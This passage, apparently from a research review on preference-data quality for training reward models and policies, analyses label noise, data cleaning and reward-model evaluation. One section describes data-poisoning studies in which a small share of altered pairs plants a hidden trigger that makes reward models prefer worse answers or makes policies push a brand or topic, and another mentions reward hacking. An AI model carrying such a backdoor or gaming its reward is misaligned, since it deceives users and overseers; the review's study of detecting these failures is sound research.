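A further experiment used UltraFeedback's original labels, which GPT-4 produced, although Guo and colleagues call them human. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for all prompts. Each figure has a standard error of up to 1.7 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The experiment did not include a random 10% for comparison, so some of the gain may again come from training on less data.

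In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about variance. They score every answer, for example by its similarity to an answer from GPT-4o, and plot each prompt by the mean and variance of its answers' scores. They recommend prompts with a high mean and a low variance, for which all the answers are good. On UltraFeedback, they put the highest-variance third of prompts in one group and split the rest by mean score. They then trained Llama-3-8B on each group using both DPO and SimPO, a variant that has no reference model and averages an answer's log-probability over its length.

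| Training prompts | AlpacaEval win rate, DPO | AlpacaEval win rate, SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scores, high mean | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| Similar scores, low mean | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Very unequal scores | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| All prompts | 18.2% | 17.5% |

With DPO, the recommended third clearly beat a random third but not the full dataset. The large gain over the full dataset appeared only with SimPO, but there a random third hardly improved on the untrained model's 4.0%, so the training settings may have been poorly suited to small subsets. On Preference-Dissection, a smaller dataset with human labels, all the trained policies were within one point of each other.

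The two studies measure variance over answers from different sources. UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 models, some of them weak, so high variance often means that a poor answer lost to a decent one. Guo and colleagues used answers from a single capable model, so high variance picks out prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. Answer quality also matters particularly in DPO, because the policy learns to write more like the winners. That reason doesn't apply to reward models, which don't generate text, and neither study trained one.

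Lee and colleagues also use their scores to look for wrong labels. One UltraFeedback prompt is a question about who sings a certain song in the film *Overboard*, with an instruction to give only a short answer. GPT-4 gave 2.75 points to a response that was just the correct name, "LaVern Baker", and 3.25 points to one that named Cher and went on to an unrelated question. The similarity score was much higher for the correct answer. When Lee and colleagues replaced GPT-4's labels for the 1% of prompts where the two scores agreed least, DPO results improved slightly. With SimPO, though, the original labels did better on one of the two benchmarks.

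Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested a simpler score, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a pair's two answers, which measures how close they are in meaning. They trained reward models only on pairs scoring below 0.8. Compared with random samples of the same size, these pairs often improved the held-out accuracy of a 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more, which can presumably distinguish more similar answers. A pair that is too subtle for one model family may therefore be useful to another.

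### A benchmark of cleaning methods

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the trained model's answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average score for some of the methods.

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
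|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs with the smallest reward gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Remove pairs whose label most of six reward models reject | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Reverse the labels of those pairs instead | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Yeh and Li's reward-gap method is close to filtering by PVI. They trained eight reward models on the dataset being filtered, averaged the models' score gaps for each pair, and dropped the pairs with the lowest averages. For a single Bradley–Terry model, PVI rises with the score gap, so both rank the pairs in the same order. Dropping 30% of HH-RLHF raised the average reward, but on UltraFeedback the reward fell steadily as they dropped more pairs, from 4.11 with all pairs to 3.73 without the lowest 40%.

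Removing suspicious pairs gave a higher reward than reversing their labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons in the benchmark. Reversing the labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 40% are wrong, reversing them all leaves 60% wrong. When Yeh and Li read 50 suspicious pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many vague prompts, such as a bare greeting, for which neither label would have been much use.

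Yeh and Li also report a "win-tie rate", the share of 200 prompts on which GPT-4o judged the answer from the policy trained on cleaned data to be as good as or better than the answer from the policy trained on the original data. Most of these rates are above 50%, but that doesn't show that most methods worked, because ties count in the policy's favour. Two equally good policies that tie on 30% of prompts would each score 65%. Removing the pairs with the smallest gaps from UltraFeedback gave a rate of 68%, even though it lowered the average reward.

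The method in the last row of the table chooses prompts by their number of topic tags and ignores the labels, yet it beat the reward-gap filter on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. This makes it harder to attribute the gains to removing wrong labels. The benchmark also has no random subsets, which would show how much of the gain comes from training on less data. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without verified labels, they can't say how many of the removed labels were wrong.

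### When disagreement means a wrong label

A low PVI or a negative reward gap means that a model disagrees with a label, and either of them could be wrong. Suppose the label matches the target judgement with probability $t$, the selecting model matches it with probability $s$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the label is wrong is

$$\frac{s(1-t)}{s(1-t)+t(1-s)}$$

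This is above one half exactly when $s > t$, that is, when the model is more accurate than the labels. If the model is right on 90% of pairs and the labels on 75%, three quarters of the disputed labels are wrong, and dropping them should help. If the model is right on 75% and the labels on 95%, only 14% of the disputed labels are wrong. The rest are correct labels on pairs that the model got wrong, which are the pairs another model could learn most from.

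This could explain much of the conflict between the studies. Six strong reward models are probably better judges than a hurried crowdworker, and dropping the labels that most of them rejected helped on all four datasets. Smaller reward models trained on UltraFeedback may be worse judges than GPT-4, and dropping the pairs they found hardest hurt performance. SHP fits this explanation less well, because its labels come from noisy forum votes and the disputed tenth should contain many errors, yet a reward model trained on that tenth was about as good as one trained on the full dataset. A fair test would apply PVI and the implicit reward gap to the same pairs, with the same model, several random seeds and random subsets of equal size. It would also need a sample of expert-checked labels.

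The independence assumption fails if the model and the annotators share a bias. If both favour long answers, they agree on many wrong labels, which then look reliable. The disputed pairs include those where a careful annotator chose a better but shorter answer.

### Tests that share the bias

Zhang and colleagues tested their policies on held-out labels from the same source as the training labels, and a filter scores better on such a test if it strengthens the source's biases. In the earlier hypothetical mixture of careful but error-prone raters and raters who choose the longer answer, the longer answer wins 82.5% of the time when it is better and 57.5% when it is worse. Every pair in which the shorter answer won therefore has negative PVI, and a PVI filter removes all of these pairs, which make up 27.5% of the total.

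In the pairs that remain after filtering, the longer answer always wins, so the labels contain no information about quality. Before filtering, a reward model could learn a larger score gap for pairs in which the longer answer was also better, about 1.55 compared with 0.30. Accuracy on held-out labels from the same raters is 72.5% both before and after filtering, so this test would not reveal the loss.

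Outside tests avoid this problem, but they may still share a bias with the data. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o judged the policies that Qi and colleagues trained on it. In the cleaning benchmark, one of the methods used GPT-4o to remove labels, and GPT-4o also judged the resulting policies.

More training data can also raise held-out accuracy without improving results on outside tests. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on increasingly large samples of four datasets. Held-out accuracy rose with sample size, but RewardBench scores mostly didn't, and some fell. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the best safety scores at every size. When 10,000 pairs already do about as well on RewardBench as the full dataset, a selected subset's match with the full dataset on that benchmark may have little to do with the score used to select it.

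## Experiments that corrupt the labels

Researchers who corrupt the labels themselves know how many they changed and how, whereas in the selection experiments nobody knew which of the original labels were wrong. They have flipped labels at random, used labels from a biased teacher and altered pairs as an attacker would. Most reward models still ranked answers fairly well with 30% of the labels flipped at random. In another experiment, altering 0.5% of the pairs in a consistent pattern pushed accuracy on the targeted pairs below chance.

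### Random flips

Shen and colleagues flipped random labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a public set of LMArena votes from which they removed the ties. They trained reward models from four language models on each dataset. The table shows how much of its best held-out accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMArena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
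|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are extremely robust to noise, and that accuracy barely changes until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong. RewardBench scores for chat and safety also changed little until about 40% were wrong.

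These percentages make the result look better than it is, because random guessing is right half the time. If a reward model was right on 70% of pairs before the flips, random guessing would keep 71% of that accuracy. A model that kept 78.9%, as Llama 2 did on HH-RLHF, would fall to about 55% accuracy and lose three quarters of its advantage over chance. One that kept 95% would fall to 66.5% and lose about a sixth.

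The theory of random flips explains some of this pattern. With 30% of labels flipped, a developer needs about six times as many pairs to reach the same error, so the noisy dataset is about as useful as a clean one 16% of its size. When the researchers trained on smaller samples of unflipped data, 10% to 25% of the HH-RLHF pairs gave 95% of the full accuracy, depending on the model, while PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half. Flips should therefore hurt PKU-SafeRLHF more, but three of the four models lost more accuracy on HH-RLHF, and all four kept less than the roughly 95% predicted for that dataset. The networks may have memorised some of the flipped labels, which would reduce accuracy more than a smaller sample would. The table has no error bars, so chance differences between training runs could also be responsible.

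### Why accuracy holds up while bits fall

Shen and colleagues must have left the test labels intact. If they had also flipped 30% of the test labels, a reward model that was right on 70% of pairs would have been right on at most 58%, which is 83% of its earlier accuracy. Most entries in the table are well above 83%.

Someone auditing a noisy dataset has no intact labels to test on, only held-out labels with the same errors as the training labels. The next table shows the difference between testing on intact labels and testing on noisy ones, for a calibrated reward model that is 70% confident on every pair before any flips. It assumes enough training data for the model to keep ranking the answers in the same order.

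| Labels flipped | Accuracy on intact labels | Accuracy on flipped labels | Usable information in the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% | 0.119 bits |
| 10% | 70% | 66% | 0.075 bits |
| 20% | 70% | 62% | 0.042 bits |
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 0.019 bits |
| 40% | 70% | 54% | 0.005 bits |

At 30% flips, usable information falls by 84%, although the reward model still picks the same answer in every pair. These figures are inferred from the flip formula, since Shen and colleagues report neither losses nor bits.

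The estimate in bits also drops, though by less, when the reward model is evaluated on intact labels. The model trained with flips predicts 58% for pairs where the intact labels favour one answer 70% of the time. Its loss on those labels gives an estimate of 0.074 bits, against 0.119 for the model trained without flips. This smaller drop is due only to underconfidence, so rescaling the score gaps would recover the missing bits.

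Shen and colleagues observed this loss of confidence for every dataset and model size. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, fastest for HH-RLHF and LMArena. They suggest that HH-RLHF may have contained more noise from the start, but honest disagreement between annotators would have the same effect. The LMArena reward models still kept more than 92% of their accuracy, so flipping labels can affect confidence and ranking differently.

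Shen and colleagues found that flipping labels improved the calibration of reward models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench. Expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true, fell from 0.183 without flips to 0.086 with 30% flips. The original model was probably overconfident on RewardBench, and the flips reduced its confidence. In the example, the original model was already calibrated, so reducing its confidence makes calibration worse. A low calibration error is not evidence of learnable signal, since a model that predicts 50% for every pair has a calibration error of zero on balanced labels.

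### Random grades

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to predict HelpSteer2's grades from −3 to +3 by learning which range of score gaps corresponds to each grade. To test robustness, they replaced some of the training grades with random ones and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them all.

A random grade favours the wrong answer only about half the time, so replacing 50% of grades with random ones does roughly as much damage as flipping 25% of labels. The last column below, which is inferred from this, gives the share of usable information about the winner that would remain if most predictions were close to 50%. The true share would be smaller for more confident predictions.

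| Grades replaced | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy | Bits remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 100% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% | about 56% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% | about 25% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% | about 6% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 0% |

With three quarters of the grades replaced with random ones, the reward model still ranked 72% of RewardBench pairs correctly, though the labels would have lost about 94% of their usable information. Some of the category scores behind these averages are unreliable. The model trained entirely on random grades scored 66.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, while the model trained with half the grades intact scored 61.9%. Random grades can't teach reasoning, so a category score from one training run can evidently be far from what the labels support.

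Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves a grade one step up or down with equal probability. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they shifted every grade. The test doesn't support their conclusion that the method absorbs systematic biases. A one-step shift can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse it. Because upward and downward shifts are equally likely, they also give a reward model no consistent bias to learn. A bias towards long answers would be a much harder test.

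### Why some datasets tolerate more flips

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) offers an explanation for the differences between datasets. Im and Li wanted data with fewer errors than HH-RLHF, so they used sets of statements Anthropic had written to test models for particular traits. The preferred response depends on whether a statement expresses the trait. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, in steps of five percentage points, and trained language models with direct preference optimisation and two related methods. They therefore tested policies through their implicit rewards, without a separate reward model.

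Accuracy held up under more flipped labels for a willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between agents that can't communicate) than for a desire to remove safety precautions. Im and Li attribute this to separation, which they measure as the distance between the network's average internal representation of statements that express the trait and of those that don't. In Llama-3.1-8B, this distance was 18.3 for acausal trades and 5.1 for removing safety precautions.

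Their set-up shows why separation helps. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average representations of the two classes, and suppose the classes are equally large. If each label flips with probability $e$, the expected difference between the averages that the network sees in training is

$$\big[(1-e)\mu_+ + e\mu_-\big]-\big[(1-e)\mu_- + e\mu_+\big] = (1-2e)(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

Flips shrink the difference but don't change its direction, so a network that learns to separate the classes along this direction still separates them correctly. Accuracy falls once the difference is so small that random variation in the sample can hide it, which takes more flips when the classes are further apart or the sample is larger. For classes that aren't tightly clustered, Im and Li find that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, the same factor as in the earlier bound for noisy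 preference pairs. Their analysis covers only the early part of training, so it leaves out the memorisation that may have hurt the reward models on HH-RLHF.

Separation, like usable information, depends on both the model and the data. For the safety trait, the distance was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model. Robustness to flips increased in the same order. The results of Shen and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. Llama 2 Chat was more robust to flips on HH-RLHF than base Llama 2, but so was TinyLlama, which has a seventh of the parameters.

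Im and Li's experiments are also an extreme case of high accuracy with few bits per label. If a network can separate two classes perfectly and 40% of the labels are flipped, each label contains only 0.029 bits. With enough labels, the network could still classify nearly every intact example correctly. This is again an inference, because Im and Li didn't measure bits.

### A teacher with a known bias

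Flips that follow the text are harder to study because researchers rarely know how biased a set of labels is. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, created a case where they do. In their simulation, each answer has 20 numerical features, written $x$, and its true quality is a weighted sum $w^{\top}x$. A teacher labels pairs using slightly wrong weights:

$$r_{\text{teacher}}(x) = (w+\mu v)^{\top}x$$

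Here $v$ is a fixed unit vector, and $\mu$ sets the size of the bias. The teacher might, for example, give too much weight to length. Frankel and colleagues varied $\mu$ from 0 to 1 and gave the reward model 5,000 teacher labels and 50 noisy labels from simulated humans. They tested it on 10,000 pairs with the true ranking.

Frankel and colleagues don't estimate usable information, but it can be worked out from their design. The teacher applies a deterministic linear rule, and the reward model is also linear, so it can reproduce every teacher label. Each teacher label therefore contains one bit of usable information at every level of bias, while each human label contains less because the simulated annotators make random errors. An auditor who compared the two sources by usable information would prefer the teacher, however biased it was.

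If $w$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors and the features vary equally in all directions, the teacher agrees with the true ranking on 85% of pairs at $\mu=0.5$ and on 75% at $\mu=1$. In both cases, a reward model trained on enough teacher labels would still reach almost 100% accuracy on held-out teacher labels.

When the bias was small (up to about 0.4), training on the teacher's labels alone still worked better than training on the 50 human labels. This is sensible, because 50 noisy labels leave a lot to chance. The method that Frankel and colleagues propose, ABC-Align, combines both sources. It compares the two kinds of label on the pairs that have both, and uses the result to correct each training step. The weight $a$ controls the strength of the correction. At $a=1$ the correction removes the teacher's bias on average, and at $a=0$ the bias remains in full. With unlimited teacher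 labels, the best weight is

$$a^{*} = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias in the training step, $n$ is the number of human labels used for it and $S/n$ is the random error that a full correction would leave. A large bias or many human labels justify a strong correction. If the bias is small and human labels are few, the correction would add more error than it removes. In the simulation, the method nearly matched training on teacher labels alone when the bias was small, and its accuracy declined gradually as the bias grew.

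Frankel and colleagues also tried the method on the Skywork pairs, with reward models built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They kept the original labels for 5% of the pairs and used smaller reward models to label the rest. They treat the original labels as human, although many come from machines. They report that the smaller models' disagreements with the original labels tended to concern verbosity and formatting. The size of this bias is unknown, unlike in the simulation.

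| Teacher | Agreement with original labels | Original 5% only | All labels pooled | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Pooling all the labels helped with the two better teachers and hurt with the two worse ones. The untrained scoring layer's labels agree with the original ones no more often than chance, but a reward model can learn to imitate them because the layer computes them from the text rather than at random. When these labels made up 95% of the data, accuracy fell from 66% to 55%. Usable information measured on the pooled labels might well have been high.

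Two of the results for ABC-Align are odd. It did better with the second-best teacher than with the best, and it gained five points from a teacher whose labels were no better than chance. The table has no error bars, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

### Poisoned pairs

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) provides the clearest test of poisoned labels on reward models. The attack aims to make the reward model prefer the wrong answer when a prompt contains a trigger, a piece of text the attacker has chosen. The table shows accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs and on pairs whose prompts contain the trigger.

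| Pairs altered | 7 billion parameters, ordinary | 7 billion, targeted | 13 billion parameters, ordinary | 13 billion, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Ordinary held-out accuracy didn't reveal the attack. For the smaller model, it was slightly higher after poisoning than before. But on the targeted pairs, accuracy dropped below 50% when the attacker altered only one pair in 200.

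Altering 10% of the pairs reduced the smaller reward model's accuracy on targeted pairs from 73.3% to 27.2%. The model still distinguished the better answer from the worse one about as well as before, but it now usually gave the worse one the higher score. If the attacker's labels are the reverse of the originals, the model predicts 72.8% of them correctly. The usual conversion from accuracy gives about 0.16 bits per pair, the same as before the attack.

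An estimate of usable information for the whole dataset would therefore probably have missed the poison too, though the study didn't compute one. Altering 0.5% of the pairs would have raised the average by less than altering 1% did in the earlier calculation, and that rise was already within the margin of error. To find the attack, an auditor would need to test the reward model on prompts that contain the trigger and compare its choices with trusted labels.

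Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested how such attacks affect policies in *PoisonBench*. They trained 22 open language models with direct preference optimisation after altering 3% of HH-RLHF so that the models would mention a particular brand or political topic whenever a prompt contained the trigger. Averaged over four such targets, the rate of mentions rose by between 0.7 and 82 percentage points, depending on the model. On prompts without the trigger, it usually changed by less than 2 points. Larger models weren't consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average effect rose from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

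A second experiment altered 5% of UltraFeedback to make answers worse in one respect when the trigger was present. Helpfulness, as scored by a public reward model, fell by 21 to 58 points, while honesty fell by at most 12. The effect also spread to similar triggers that weren't in the training data. An auditor who removes only a trigger's exact wording from user prompts may therefore leave much of the problem in place.

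Fu and colleagues report that the effect is log-linear in the share of altered pairs, and infer that even a very small share can matter. Their fitted equations are hard to reconcile with their main results. If the logarithm is natural, the equation for Qwen-1.5-14B and the brand Tesla gives a mention rate of about 6% when 3% of the pairs are altered, but the main experiment found a rise of 65 points. The finding that a few per cent of the pairs can be enough doesn't depend on this equation.

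*PoisonBench* doesn't report held-out accuracy on preference pairs, so it can't show whether that measure would have exposed the attack. The near-normal behaviour on prompts without the trigger suggests that it wouldn't have. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) supports the same conclusion, since with 10% of HH-RLHF pairs poisoned, two language models still improved on an ordinary benchmark while showing more of the unwanted behaviour.

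Training methods designed for noisy labels offer little protection. Fu and colleagues tested Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss in a similar attack on Llama-2-7B, again measuring how far the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness fell. The average drop was 28.6 points with the correction and 30.0 without it. IPO, which uses a squared loss instead of the logistic one, reduced the drop to 22.7 points, but the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts also changed more.

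The correction fails because it is designed for flips that are unrelated to the text. Such flips pull predictions towards 50%, so the correction moves every prediction away from 50% and never changes which answer the model prefers. If poisoned labels have made a model 70% confident in the worse answer on targeted prompts, correcting for 10% flips raises that confidence to 75%.

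## Whether predictable labels yield the intended behaviour

The poisoned reward models looked normal on ordinary held-out pairs and failed only on the prompts the attacker had targeted. A similar failure can happen without an attacker, because a policy in training moves towards the answers the reward model scores highest, and these may be unlike any that people judged.

### How training amplifies a small bias

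The best policy under the standard objective, with starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and penalty strength $\tau$, has a known form:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but one is a hundred words longer and the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher for its length. The model then predicts that people choose the longer answer 55% of the time. This preference provides only 0.007 bits of information, too little for most estimates to detect. But with $\tau = 0.05$, a setting from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the best policy under this objective writes the longer answer $\exp(0.2/0.05)\approx 55$ times as often as the shorter one.

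Training usually stops before this optimum. The formula also amplifies differences in quality, so the policy still favours a clearly better short answer. Length matters most when the policy's likely answers are about equally good, and a policy that can no longer improve an answer can still make it longer.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how Nvidia trained a family of reasoning models, reports that the policy raised its scores by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The largest reward model also gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges the answers. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't reliably produce better ArenaHard results.

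### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

A reward model may also be much less accurate on the policy's answers than on the dataset's. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both accuracies in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* To avoid paying annotators, they treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as ground truth and used them to relabel UltraFeedback. They then trained five reward models on data with different shares of answers written by Pythia-2.8B, the policy they planned to train. The sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself, with its scores compressed but kept in the same order.

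The table also gives the reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the policy's answers to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing their variances.

| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training pairs from the policy | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
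| 25% from the policy | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 50% from the policy | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 75% from the policy | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| All from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| ArmoRM | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's answers was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's answers. By the usual conversion from accuracy, it extracted 0.21 bits per UltraFeedback pair and 0.02 bits per pair of the policy's answers. Part of the drop is probably because one policy's answers are closer in quality than answers from 17 different models. Even the reward model trained entirely on the policy's answers ranked only 66% of those pairs correctly.

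Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's answers trained the policy poorly. They also tended to cause reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Policy-gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) sample answers and make the ones with above-average scores more likely. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy learns very slowly, even if the tiny differences are all in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that the time $T$ the policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

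$$T \;\ge\; C\,\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The bound holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's scores. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long.

Their next theorem concerns a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer. For any starting policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and a very inaccurate one that improves it much faster. The accurate one gives almost equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate one scores a single good answer far above the rest and may rank all the others backwards. With 1,000 possible answers, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but the policy soon learns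 to write the good answer. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy.

In the experiment, the policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed version of ArmoRM than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, the policy's ArmoRM score rose faster with one of the trained reward models than with ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from the trained reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

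After one epoch, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. These figures cover only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Among the other five, variance rises with accuracy on the policy's own answers, so it is unclear which of the two caused the larger gains in true reward. The squeezed ArmoRM is a cleaner test because it differs from the original only in variance. High variance isn't enough either. In a further test with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

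Usable information reflects the size of score gaps, but only for pairs in the dataset. A reward model could gain many bits by separating GPT-4's answers from a weak model's and still barely distinguish between answers from a single policy.

### Votes on the trained policies

ArmoRM supplied the ground truth in these experiments, so they can't show whether people would like the resulting policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had already tested this with Chatbot Arena users in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 votes from the site and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Each of these prompts has 32 responses from the same language model. Frick and colleagues wanted to know which of 12 metrics computed on these data would predict the quality of the policy a reward model produces.

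Frick and colleagues had nine popular reward models each score 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the winner, and an answer of random rank became the loser. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to the site cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the nine resulting policies with each other and with three unmodified Llama models.

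The best policy scored 1,216 on the site's rating scale and the unmodified Llama scored 1,178, which means the policy would win about 55% of direct comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the unmodified model, within the margin of error. Larger reward models weren't reliably better. The one with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-scoring policy, and a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 20-billion-parameter version by 31 points.

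A reward model's accuracy on individual human votes best predicted the policy's performance. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and that performance. Accuracy on the checkable prompts was less predictive, and how well the reward model reproduced the overall ranking of the 20 chatbots in the data predicted almost nothing. In MultiPref, too, chatbot rankings were identical despite disagreement about individual pairs. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with policy performance among these strong reward models.

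With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Picking the best of many metrics after the fact also makes the correlation look stronger. The final human votes come from the same site as the votes in the benchmark, so a reward model that had learned those voters' liking for headings and lists would do well on both. When Frick and colleagues corrected the final ratings for style, the ratings' correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on checkable answers didn't change.

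Length can be a poor guide when answers are either right or wrong. The benchmark includes a crude baseline called "NaiveVerbosityModel" which, judging by its name, prefers the longer answer. It chose the correct answer in 46% of pairs overall and in only 31% of programming pairs.

### Later tests of the same link

RewardBench 2 was designed to be harder than the original and has 1,865 prompts, mostly new ones from real users. Most prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. Malik and colleagues compared reward models' scores on this test with their results in best-of-$N$ sampling and PPO training. For best-of-$N$ sampling, they used each of 113 reward models to select from 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven benchmarks. They also used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO.

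Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. They used RLOO, an alternative to PPO that needs less compute, and again treated ArmoRM's scores as the ground truth.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Reward models | Check on the result | Correlation with accuracy |
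|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | Best of 16 | 113 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | PPO | 17 | Nine benchmarks | Rough signal among low scorers only |
| Shang and colleagues | RLOO | 13 per policy | ArmoRM's scores | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Best-of-$N$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model only has to rank answers the policy already writes. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal in that setting. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than among nine strong ones. But Shang and colleagues also used a wide range and found weak correlations, so range can't be the whole explanation. Most of the benchmarks in the best-of-16 test and most prompts in RewardBench 2 have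 definite right answers, so the 0.87 correlation is more informative about correctness than about taste.

In the PPO experiment, the starting policy averaged 54.1 on its benchmarks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised this to about 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results, because they came from a different language model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model, rather than reuse the finished reward model.

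Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy may also fail to predict the result because some errors help. In their simplified setting, the push that training gives an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the policy's current average. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with scores of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average score is −0.80. The push is 0.018 for the excellent answer and 0.160 for the mediocre one, so the policy learns to write the mediocre answer and can stall there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1 would be less accurate, but the policy would learn to write the excellent answer without stalling at the mediocre one.

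They therefore propose a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores the worse answer below the policy's average, since training rarely moves the policy towards such an answer. This measure usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4.

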